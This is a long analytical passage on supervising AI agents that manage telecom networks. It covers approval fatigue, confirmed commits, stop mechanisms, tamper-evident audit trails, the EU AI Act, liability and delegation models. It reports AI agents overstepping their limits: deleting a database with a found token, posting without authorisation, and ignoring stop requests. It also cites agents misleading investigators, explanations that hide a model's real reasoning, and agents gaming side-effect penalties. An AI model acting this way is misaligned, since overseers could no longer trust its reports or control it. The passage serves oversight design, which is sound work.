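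If the reviewers in the earlier example caught bad changes at these rates and wrongly refused 3% of good ones, asking them would be worth 6 × 0.17 − 7 × 0.03 = 0.81 early in a session. After 50 prompts it would be worth 0.09, compared with 6 for a perfect reviewer. The 3% is a guess based on how often Claude Code users refuse prompts. These results contradict the assumption that people err mainly when little is at stake, because the planted commands mattered most.

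The testers were not working on their own code and risked nothing by approving. A network engineer who gets five tickets a night, all about a network they know, should do considerably better. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the classifier the default in a product it sells. People do seem to pay attention when a question deserves it, since users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some presumably just wanted a different plan, so this figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. Still, it suggests that an engineer will think harder about one plan for the evening's traffic than about 20 separate link costs.

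Replacing the person with a classifier brings back the problem of implied authority. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and its August article still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

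### How supervision loosens with experience

People who get tired of prompts often switch them off. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These users were approving a policy instead of each action, but they had written the policy mainly to stop the interruptions.

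Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' oversight of an AI agent changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

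That is plausible, though the interruptions don't show that people stepped in at the right moments. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the shift towards automatic approval is simply users changing a setting. Software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test code before they release it, whereas a routing change affects customers at once.

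Anthropic argues from these findings that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers rules that test whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, but the testers' results support its argument against approving every action. The test it prefers is harder to meet on a network. At three in the morning, "able to intervene" may mean that an engineer could log in within 20 minutes, which is useful only if the system's changes can wait that long or be undone.

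### Undoing a change

Approval matters less when mistakes can be caught and reversed quickly. If the operator could detect a bad change within minutes and undo it, the loss in the earlier example might fall from 20 to 3. Acting at once would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1, and asking a perfect reviewer first would add only 0.9.

Network engineers have a tool for this called the *confirmed commit*. It is an optional feature of NETCONF, a protocol that software uses to change the settings of routers and other devices, and the standard that defines it, RFC 6241, dates from 2011. To raise the cost of the Bordeaux–Paris link from 10 to 25, an agent could combine a confirmed commit with the checks that Smith and Pai propose in their expired Internet-Draft:

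1. The agent saves the current settings. If this fails, Smith and Pai forbid the change and require the agent to alert a person.
2. The agent sends the new cost as a confirmed commit. The router applies it immediately and starts a timer.
3. The agent takes fresh measurements and looks for new problems.
4. If all is well, the agent sends a second, ordinary commit, which makes the change permanent. If that never arrives, the router restores the old settings.

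Hansford (2013), in *RFC Errata*, quotes the NETCONF standard's rule that the device must undo a change if a second commit doesn't confirm it in time. The default deadline is ten minutes, but the agent can set a different one. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, a guide for the company's routers, points out that this restores access when a change has cut off the engineer who made it, so nobody has to go to the router to fix it.

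When an agent routinely confirms its own change, the confirmation shows only that the agent can still reach the router. The operator could instead require the second commit to come from a person or from a separate program that checks the load on the Lyon path. If a person has to confirm, the system can still act before the link fills up, but the change reverts at the deadline unless somebody approves it. For a change triggered by a forecast, this seems to me better than waiting for approval before acting or using a plain veto period, provided that a few minutes of a bad change do little damage.

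The confirmed commit also has risks. If the agent's connection to the router drops before the deadline, the router immediately restores the old settings, unless the agent marked the change as persistent. Kent explains in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* that a persistent change then ends only when the timer runs out or someone cancels it. For the Madrid–Paris reroute, the second commit also has to reach both routers, or only half of the change will last. Restoring the old settings can also erase an unrelated correction that an engineer made in the meantime.

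Monitoring software often suppresses repeated alarms, which can make the check in step 3 unreliable. Under Smith and Pai's defaults, an agent waits 300 seconds before it reports the same anomaly again. A check made during that time could miss a continuing problem, so they require the check to ignore the waiting period. They also want the agent to undo a change at the first new warning, before the damage becomes critical.

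### Effects that outlast a rollback

Restoring a setting doesn't undo everything the setting affected. If the reroute overloads the Lyon path for ten minutes, an operator can set the cost back to 10, but that won't reconnect the calls that dropped. The rollback also moves the traffic a second time and may bring back the congestion that the change was meant to prevent. Nor can an operator recover money paid to another carrier or make a stranger forget data that an agent has exposed.

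Smith and Pai let an agent take an action it can't roll back only when the problem is already critical, and by default only once per target in 24 hours. This rules out irreversible actions based on a forecast alone, since a forecast overflow is not yet a critical problem. But the restriction depends on whether the agent can restore the setting, and it can always restore a link cost, whatever happens to the calls in the meantime. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public platform appeared irreversible. This is reassuring about ordinary office and coding work, but it is weak evidence about networks, where a change can be reversible and still disrupt calls. An operator deciding which changes need approval should consider what a customer would lose before the rollback finished.

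### Stopping, pausing and escalating

An operator must also be able to stop the system itself. Smith and Pai require that a person can withdraw the agent's authority immediately at any time, and that the agent may not ask for confirmation or delay the withdrawal. Their emergency stop shuts the agent down completely. A separate pause stops the agent from making changes but leaves monitoring and alerts running, which is useful during maintenance. Each mechanism must work even if the other fails.

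They recommend that the emergency stop use signals from the device's operating system, which don't depend on the language model. Summer Yue's messages telling her agent to stop deleting emails were not backed by such signals. However, shutting an agent down can itself change the network. If the agent has a change still unconfirmed when its connection closes, the router may restore the old settings and cause another reroute.

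The agent must also escalate, meaning hand the problem to a person, in situations that include a proposed action above the risk ceiling, an automatic rollback, three failed attempts at the same problem (by default), and signs that the network's routers are already recalculating their routes after a disturbance. Its message must describe the problem, what the agent has tried, the state of the device, the suggested next steps and the urgency. This gives a hurried engineer a better chance of deciding well than a bare request to approve a link cost would.

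After escalating, the agent may not try the same fix again unless a person re-enables it or the problem clears and later returns. If a link fills up every evening and clears every night, an engineer who refuses the reroute on Monday could get the same ticket every evening after that, which is likely to cause approval fatigue. The operator should let a refusal last for a set period or until conditions change.

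If the agent can't reach a person through any of its notification channels, Smith and Pai allow it only to monitor. They reason that nobody could intervene if a change caused harm, and that a missed repair generally does less damage than a wrong one. Anthropic's Claude Code has a harsher version of this rule. After its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

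The monitoring-only rule is weaker than it looks, because the channels include email, ticketing systems and system logs. An agent that can deliver a ticket to an empty office counts as having reached a person and may keep making changes. The rule is also very strict in another way. A serious fault can cut the agent off from its notification channels just when the network most needs repair, and the agent then couldn't use even the emergency powers its operator had granted for the ambulance calls. An operator could make the first problem less likely by requiring a reply from someone on duty every few hours. The second has no equally simple solution, and it is probably right to accept some longer outages rather than let an unsupervised agent change a failing network.

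### Deutsche Telekom's mixture

The German operator Deutsche Telekom combines several of these arrangements. At an industry forum in 2025, its head of network strategy, Ahmed Hafez, said the company lets AI agents make most decisions themselves, choosing from a finite list of safe actions. A human team reviews what they do. TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* quotes him as saying, "We can stop the AI at any point."

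The company's RAN Guardian agent, which went live in Germany in November 2025, is an example of this. Geelen writes in the company's launch announcement that it searches public sources for events that will draw crowds, estimates their size and checks whether nearby antennas can cope. It then reallocates capacity or adjusts settings, and records the results. In *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, Geelen reports that the agent started more than 100 such changes by itself at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites around some 130 large events and adjusted the only five that reached peak load.

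Speed explains why the company removed human approval better than volume alone does. A hundred changes a month is three or four a day, few enough for a person to approve each one. But a crowd may have moved on by the time an engineer approves extra capacity, and the company says the time needed to manage a major event fell from hours to about a minute. These are promotional figures from the operator and its supplier, and they don't include how many of the changes were unnecessary or had to be reversed.

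Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reports that Deutsche Telekom wants increasingly autonomous networks while retaining human approval for critical changes. The company also sells business customers a product that rates each action by risk and can be set to require approval every time for particularly critical ones, as its staff describe in *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide* (2026).

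This fits the calculations above, since it saves people's attention for the changes where a veto is worth most. It depends on sorting the changes correctly, and the same change can belong in different groups on different evenings. Raising the routing cost of the Bordeaux–Paris link is routine when the Lyon path is half empty, but an engineer should see the proposal first when that path is nearly full or carrying a city's emergency calls.

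## Audit trails and responsibility for outcomes

The morning after the Madrid–Paris reroute, the operator's staff can see in the logs that the cost of the Bordeaux–Paris link went from 10 to 25. They can't tell from that entry whether the link was at risk, or whether the system had authority to change its cost. To judge the change by more than its result, they need an *audit trail*, a lasting record of what the system did, why, and under what authority.

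### One complete record

For each change, Smith and Pai require a record of the time, the anomaly that triggered it, the full prompt and response, the state of the target before and after, the outcome, and whether the agent acted alone or with a person's approval. By default, the operator should keep these records for at least 365 days.

This list suits the repair of a fault, but it omits the rule that gave the agent authority and the name of the person who approved the change. A change triggered by a forecast also needs a record of the forecast. The invented record below adds these. It assumes that the operator lets the system change this link's cost without asking, which Smith and Pai's default risk ceiling would not allow.

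| Question | Entry | On Smith and Pai's list? |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen, and which system acted? | 14 October 2026, 19:04. Decision 4417, account "routing-ai-02" | Time only |
| What changed? | OSPF cost of the Bordeaux–Paris link, at both ends, from 10 to 25. Copies of both routers' settings for the link before and after | Yes |
| What set it off? | A forecast overflow. Load was 78% and delay was normal at 18 ms | Yes, as an anomaly |
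| What did the system expect without a change? | A 0.30 probability of overflow by 20:04. Threshold for acting: 0.10. Forecasting model 3.2 | No |
| What did it expect from the change? | Delay of 23 ms, and 70% load on the busiest link of the Lyon path | No |
| Which alternatives did it reject? | Waiting (expected cost $15,000). A link cost of 20, which would split the traffic over both paths ($9,000). Another carrier (no authority to buy). The chosen change had an expected cost of $5,500 | No |
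| What was the prompt? | "Bordeaux–Paris: 0.30 chance of overflow by 20:04. Lyon path: 70% load if all traffic moves. Expected costs: wait $15,000, split $9,000, move all $5,500. Choose one or refer to a person." | Yes |
| What was the response? | "Move all. The link is likely to overflow within the hour, and the Lyon path has room." | Yes |
| Which grant of authority applied? | Mandate 12 (low delay, Madrid–Paris) and allow-list rule 4, version 3: link costs from 10 to 39, if the Lyon path stays below 80% load | No |
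| Who approved it? | Nobody approved this change. The head of network operations approved rule 4 on 2 September 2026 | Only that the system acted alone |
| What followed? | At 19:20, delay was 23 ms and the Lyon path was at 71%. The change expired at 20:04 and both costs returned to 10. Whether the link would have overflowed is unknown | Yes |
| Which record came before? | Record 4416, with its hash (a short code computed from its contents) | No |

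Agents that each control one router, as Smith and Pai's do, would write two records here, and a shared decision number would connect them.

The version number of rule 4 matters because the operator may have changed the rule by the time anyone reads the record. Smith and Pai require the agent to log all its settings except passwords whenever it starts, so staff can find out what the rule allowed that evening. They also require the agent to stop making changes if it can't write to its audit trail.

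An audit trail needs more than the saved prompt, because the same prompt can produce a different response the next day. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, points out that developers usually build some randomness into language models.

### Forecasts that led to no change

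Suppose the system makes 1,000 forecasts. In 100 cases it forecasts a 0.30 probability of overflow and moves the traffic. In the other 900 it forecasts 0.02 and does nothing. If the low forecasts are right, about 18 of those 900 links will overflow. If staff count 135 overflows instead, the true rate is 0.15, above the 0.10 threshold, and the system should have moved that traffic too.

An operator that records only changes would never find this out. The 900 cases are good evidence because the system did nothing to alter their outcome, but they cover only the low forecasts. The operator still has to withhold some changes at random to check the high forecasts.

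Records of inaction are also useful after an outage. If a link overflowed and the system did nothing, it may have forecast a probability of 0.09, just under the threshold. Or it may have stopped receiving measurements, or a rule may have blocked its proposed change. The operator would fix each of these differently.

Smith and Pai partly address this. Their agent must log every decision about whether something is an anomaly, with the measured value, the normal range and the calculation, even when it decides that nothing is wrong. They also recommend a notification whenever a safety rule blocks an action. An operator would need to do the same for forecasts.

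Forecast records need little storage. A forecast every five minutes for each of 1,000 links makes 288,000 records a day. At one kilobyte each, a year's records take up about 105 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Security is a bigger concern. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted damage.

### The model's explanation

In the sample record, the model's stated reason for the change is that the link was "likely to overflow", but the forecast it received gave overflow a probability of only 0.30. The change was still sensible under the cost-loss rule.

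Even when a language model's explanation matches the numbers, nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

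Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one.

These models are old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the problem remains. In more than half of the incidents that METR collected in 2026, the agent also did something to mislead. A deliberately false explanation from such an agent would be worse than an inaccurate one, because it could steer investigators away from the overstepping.

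An operator can test an explanation by running the saved prompt again with different facts. Suppose engineers run the sample prompt 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the probability lowered to 0.02 and the expected costs adjusted to match. If the model chooses to move all the traffic 19 times in both cases, the forecast made no difference to its choice, even if its explanation cites the forecast. The test requires the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn. It also shows only how the model tends to respond, so it can't prove what happened on the evening in question.

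Staff can check most of the record without relying on the explanation. For example, a link cost of 25 is within rule 4 and a cost of 60 would be outside it, whatever the model's reason for choosing the value.

### Actions outside the log

An audit trail is useful only for the actions it records. PocketOS's agent deleted the database using a token it had found, so a log that covered only the tools its owners had deliberately given it could have missed the deletion. The Meta agent posted on a forum without authorisation, and a log of changes to data settings would not have included that post.

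The Madrid–Paris system could do more than issue routing commands. It might email a neighbouring carrier, place an order in the purchasing software or assign work to a sub-agent. If the operator logs only router changes, the evening's record could look harmless even though the system had committed the company to a $4,000 purchase.

The safest arrangement is for the software that carries out each action to write the record, so that the model can't leave anything out. The operator should then compare the audit trail with records the agent doesn't control, such as each router's change history and the carriers' invoices. A router change missing from the audit trail means that either a person made it or the agent acted through a channel nobody was monitoring.

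To tell these apart, staff need to know which account made the change. CISA recommends giving the AI system its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. If an agent uses an engineer's login, the logs show its changes as the engineer's, and the engineer may be blamed for them.

### Detecting a changed record

Anyone who can edit the audit trail can alter the record of an outage. Under Smith and Pai's design, they could also loosen the agent's limits, because the agent uses the audit trail to count its recent changes. If someone deletes three records from the past hour, the agent can make three more changes than the hourly limit allows.

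A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and the code for each record is computed from the record and the previous code together:

code of record *n* = hash(record *n*, code of record *n* − 1).

In a simplified example, each record contains only a link cost. Its code is the last two digits of (7 × the previous code + the link cost), with the previous code set to zero for the first record.

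| Record | Link cost | Original code | Code if someone changes record 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 95 | 90 |
| 3 | 10 | 75 | 40 |

Changing one number in record 2 changes its code and the code of the next record. An auditor who recalculates the codes will find they no longer match the stored ones. With only 100 possible codes, a forger could easily find a different link cost that gives the same code. Real hash functions have so many possible codes that finding a match is impractical.

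The forger could still recalculate every code from record 2 onwards and replace the whole chain. To guard against this, the operator needs a copy of the latest code where the forger can't reach it. That copy also exposes a forger who deletes the last few records, which would leave the rest of the chain intact. Smith and Pai recommend forwarding records to a separate log system. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* describes a design that also signs a receipt for every action, using a secret key that the agent can't reach.

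A hash chain protects only what is in the log. If the system recorded a load of 70% when the true load was 95%, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. It also can't reveal an action that was never logged, or identify who altered an entry.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some logging and human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, high-risk infrastructure systems are those intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telecommunications networks.

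The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the amending text, includes a new rule that excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

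Draft guidelines from the European Commission classify an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk because it directly protects people and equipment. The Madrid–Paris system exists to keep delay low, which is performance optimisation, so its purpose alone would not make it high-risk. It might still qualify because of the consequences of failure, if it could cut off ambulance calls by overloading a path. An operator of such a network therefore can't rule out high-risk status just by calling the system an optimiser. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the route to high-risk status as "narrow", which is probably right for most systems that control network traffic.

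The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. According to the appliedAI Institute, organisations that use the system must also keep logs for at least six months, and they must report serious incidents. Smith and Pai recommend keeping logs for about twice as long, and a claim over an outage could easily arrive after six months.

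For infrastructure, Article 12 doesn't specify log fields such as a forecast's probability or the rule that authorised an action. Technical standards may fill this gap, but before the amendment Help Net Security found two relevant drafts and no finished standard. An operator could therefore meet the logging duty and still be unable to answer several questions in the sample record.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The operator must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These rules don't require a person to approve every infrastructure change, so a closed-loop system can comply if somebody can supervise it effectively.

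These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure category and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

Systems already in use before the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if a supplier lawfully sells one copy before December 2027, a private operator can install another of the same design in 2029 without these duties. Many network controllers could therefore run for years without the Act requiring an audit trail, even if they count as high-risk.

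### Official guidance on operational technology

CISA's guidance applies now but is not legally binding. It covers operational technology, meaning systems that control physical processes at sites such as dams and wastewater treatment plants. It recommends logging the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and keeping an inventory of its components and anything that depends on them. These recommendations suit a telecommunications network equally well.

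The guidance is more cautious about control than the industry's plans for Level 4 networks. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before staff notice them. It recommends that any AI with active control have safety thresholds at which a person steps in, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. This caution is most justified where a wrong setting can injure someone, but applying it to every antenna adjustment in a storm would remove most of the benefit of automation.

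CISA also recommends comparing a system's false alarms with the base rate of real problems, which would have exposed the detector whose alarms were real only 9% of the time. It says that whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology is still an open question.

### Who answers for an outage

If the reroute overloads the Lyon path and customers there lose service for 40 minutes, they will normally claim against the operator first, because their contracts are with the operator. The operator is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that its software exceeded its authority. Whether the operator can recover the money from the system's supplier is harder to resolve.

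Network vendors want the operator to be in charge. In Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*, Nokia's Oguz Sunay says that the operator's policy "must govern the outcome", and Ericsson's Akhil Gokul wants operators to control agents' permissions and keep authority over changes to the network. Samsung's Arjun Nanjundappa agrees that authority matters more than who owns each component. This is good engineering advice, but it also suits the vendors, because an operator that sets all the rules will find it harder to blame its supplier.

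Nokia and Ericsson are more guarded about who is liable when AI causes an outage. Both say it depends on how the operator deployed the system, the commercial agreements, the agent's authority, the law and the facts. Neither company offers to pay or claims that the operator always should.

The article quotes no operators, and their views on liability are harder to find. Deutsche Telekom plans to keep human approval for critical changes, but that doesn't settle who pays. An operator could reply to the vendors that even if it writes every rule, it may still depend on a forecasting model that it didn't build and can't inspect. PocketOS made a similar complaint about the design of Railway's service.

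A good audit trail should at least let vendors and operators agree on the facts, but the conclusions they can draw from those facts vary.

| What the record contains | Who looks responsible | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast for Lyon used a map with a link missing | The operator, if it supplied the map | Whether the vendor's software should have caught the error |
| The system set a link cost of 60, although rule 4 allowed at most 39 | The vendor, if its software was supposed to enforce the rule | Whether the operator had altered the software |
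| An engineer approved a proposal that gave Lyon's expected load as 97% | The operator | Whether the vendor's screen made the figure easy to miss |
| The change was within the rules and the forecasts had been reliable | Neither | Who bears the loss from a reasonable decision that went badly |

The last row is the most awkward, and better logging won't resolve it. A system that acts on probabilities will sometimes cause an outage without anyone having made a mistake, and only the contract or the law can assign that loss. The operator may want to argue that leaving the traffic on the Bordeaux link would have led to a worse outage, but a record can't establish what would have happened.

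Good records can also be used against the operator. If staff read a full account of an unauthorised purchase and let the purchase stand, a court could more easily find that they ratified it. This risk is a better reason to read records promptly and object to unauthorised purchases than to keep fewer records.

If the vendor hosts the only copy of the records, an operator in a dispute with the vendor has to ask it for the evidence. CISA advises infrastructure operators to settle audit capabilities and security responsibilities in their cloud contracts, and to define everyone's role in advance to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. The operator of the Madrid–Paris system should insist on its own copy of every record and the right to rerun saved prompts on the model version that made the decision.

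## How wide a mandate should be

An audit trail lets an operator judge changes after the system has made them. The operator must first decide how much the system may do, and network designers disagree about how much to allow.

### Two views of delay and error

*The Glass Box Imperative*, by two Nokia technology executives, gives three reasons why networks must adjust themselves without a person approving each change. Conditions change faster than people can respond, modern networks are too large and complex to manage by hand, and their parts affect one another. A reroute in one part can therefore start a cycle like the one between the two controllers on the Lyon path. An engineer approving these changes one at a time might find each one reasonable and miss the cycle.

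Smith and Pai start from an agent's duty never to make the network worse. If an agent is uncertain whether an action will help, it must do nothing and call a person. It should also choose the least disruptive remedy, and they rank changing a link cost as the most disruptive of six. They forbid repairs in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as moving traffic off a link, changing the link and moving the traffic back, because an agent can't reliably predict how the steps will interact.

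These views rest on different assumptions about cost. If a change has probability *q* of helping, prevents harm *G* when it helps and causes harm *H* when it doesn't, it is worth making when

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *H*, or equivalently *q* > *H*/(*G* + *H*).

Smith and Pai assume that a wrong repair generally does more harm than a missed one. If it does four times as much harm, the system should act only when *q* is above 0.8. Nokia assumes that waiting does a lot of harm, and if it does four times as much as a mistake, the threshold falls to 0.2. Neither document gives figures. Smith and Pai's assumption seems right for a router that is faulty at night but still carrying its traffic. Nokia's seems right for a Christmas market, where extra capacity is useless once the crowd has left and an unnecessary antenna adjustment does little harm.

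The rule about uncertainty also needs a numerical threshold. A system that forecasts a 0.30 probability of overflow is uncertain whether rerouting will help, so the rule, read literally, would forbid nearly every change triggered by a forecast, however large the expected benefit.

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Nokia wants explicit limits on what agents can change, how quickly, and how far the damage from a mistake can spread. Clemm and Eckert (2026), in a draft on self-managing networks, likewise say that such networks are "not clairvoyant" and need guidance from administrators. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much discretion to allow within the limits.

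### The economics of discretion

Bengt Holmström developed an economic model of this problem in a 1978 dissertation and a 1984 paper, according to the reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025). In the model, a principal lets a better-informed delegate choose from a set of permitted actions, but the delegate's preferences differ from the principal's. A larger set lets the delegate use more of its knowledge, but also gives it more room to act on its own preferences.

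The ideal share of Madrid–Paris traffic to move to the Lyon path each evening is the share the operator would move if it knew everything the system knows. In the simplest version of the model, this share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The system knows the ideal share but prefers to move 0.2 more, perhaps because its mandate mentions delay but not the customers in Lyon. The operator's loss is the square of the difference between the share moved and the ideal share, so large errors count disproportionately.

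With full discretion, the system always moves 0.2 too much, and the loss is 0.2² = 0.040. If the operator instead fixes the share at 0.5, the average loss is 1/12 ≈ 0.083, because the fixed choice ignores everything the system knows. A cap of 0.8 does better than either. On the 60% of evenings when the ideal share is below 0.6, the system still moves 0.2 too much. On the other 40%, it moves exactly 0.8, which is the average ideal share for those evenings, and the average loss is only 0.0133. Overall, the loss is

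0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.0133 ≈ 0.029.

| Rule for the share of traffic moved | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Up to 0.6 | 0.040 |
| Up to 0.7 | 0.032 |
| Up to 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Up to 0.9 | 0.031 |
| No limit | 0.040 |

Any cap from 0.7 to 0.9 brings most of the benefit, but a cap of 0.6 is no better than none. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general condition that the best cap equals the average ideal choice over the cases in which the cap binds. In this example, a bias of *b* gives a cap of 1 − *b*. A more biased system should therefore get less discretion, and once the bias reaches 0.5, the operator should set the share rather than leave it to the system.

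In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) showed that it is best to permit a range of actions with no gaps if the principal and agent have similar enough preferences. Otherwise, it can be better to forbid some intermediate actions.

The model gives Nokia's side some support, since the case for letting the system choose is stronger when traffic is more variable. Laussel and Long (2019), who study how tightly a constitution should bind politicians, likewise find that greater uncertainty about the state of the world justifies wider discretion. When traffic varies little, so that the ideal share on a link always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a fixed share of 0.5 has an average loss of only 0.003, compared with 0.040 under full discretion.

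### Where the model fails

On most real evenings, the ideal share is zero. A system with a bias of 0.2 would move a fifth of the traffic unnecessarily on those evenings, and a cap of 0.8 would not prevent this. An operator therefore also needs a rule for when the system may act, such as a minimum forecast probability.

The operator is also unlikely to know the bias. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, proves that with squared losses a single cap is still best, however many biases are possible. But the cap should be tighter, because larger biases do disproportionate harm. If the system's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but the best cap falls from 0.80 to about 0.72.

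An operator in a new market may not even know how likely each ideal share is. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) find in *Prior-Free Delegation* that the best rule for a principal who plans for the worst possible distribution can involve lotteries. When the delegate is biased upwards, the rule randomises the response to its larger requests, which makes exaggeration less attractive. This result is hard to apply because few operators would want to route customers' traffic by lottery.

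Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that might be helpful or hostile. In their example, doctors know that 25% of patients need a treatment, and they give the AI a characteristic that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. The AI's report has to match the known total, so the AI can't plausibly claim that most of the larger group needs treatment. It can mislead the doctors about at most 1% of patients. Giving it more information about patients would increase both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

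An operator could similarly let a new system manage one link in a hundred. The protection would be weaker than in the medical example, because traffic moved off one link has to go onto others, whereas one patient's treatment doesn't affect the next patient. Limiting the load the system can add to other links would be more useful than limiting the number of links it manages.

A mandate also can't be limited by capping a single number, because changing a link cost, buying capacity and slowing customers are different kinds of action. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) identifies conditions in which the best limit is one shared budget, which lets a delegate go further on one decision by holding back on another. McGovern and colleagues find that separate limits do just as well if the principal knows nothing about how the decisions are related and certain other conditions hold,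 including that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision. Losses don't sum this way when two reroutes fill the same path, which is a reason for a shared limit on the load of the Lyon path.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, say it is unrealistic to assume anyone knows an AI's bias. They show that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement with its values and great confidence in its beliefs. Trusting it with one type of decision can make sense despite considerable disagreement, if the agent is more accurate than a person or can do things a person can't. This favours several narrow mandates over a single general one.

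### Putting a price on side effects

A cap works only for quantities that somebody thought to limit. Researchers in AI safety have looked for a way to discourage side effects without listing them all. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an action for changing how well the system could achieve other goals. In slightly simplified notation, the penalty for action *a* is

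penalty(*a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|,

and the system chooses the action with the highest

reward(*a*) − *λ* × penalty(*a*) / scale.

*Q*ᵢ(*a*) measures how well the system could achieve an additional goal *i* from then on if it took action *a*. Σ sums over all the additional goals. The scale can be the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(nothing) values, and *λ* sets how cautious the system is.

Suppose there are three additional goals for the Madrid–Paris system, each with a value of 10 if the system does nothing, so the scale is 30.

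| | Change the link cost | Slow low-priority customers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for lower delay | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Change in ability to serve Lyon | 2 | 0 |
| Change in ability to serve low-priority customers | 0 | 9 |
| Change in room for maintenance | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty divided by scale | 3/30 = 0.1 | 9/30 = 0.3 |
| Score when *λ* = 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Without the penalty, the system would slow the customers. With *λ* = 1 it changes the link cost, and with *λ* above 10 it does nothing. Surprisingly, the additional goals in Turner and colleagues' experiments didn't have to be well chosen. In small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals prevented most of the side effects tested. However, a grid world with five possible moves is much simpler than a national network.

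The formula depends on what "nothing" means, which is difficult to define when the environment changes on its own. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrate this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it. A routing system whose baseline was the network's state at 3 a.m. would have a similar incentive to throttle customers during the evening rush.

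Comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted gives the agent a different incentive, to undo its own work. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. A routing system could similarly prevent an overflow and then cause it.

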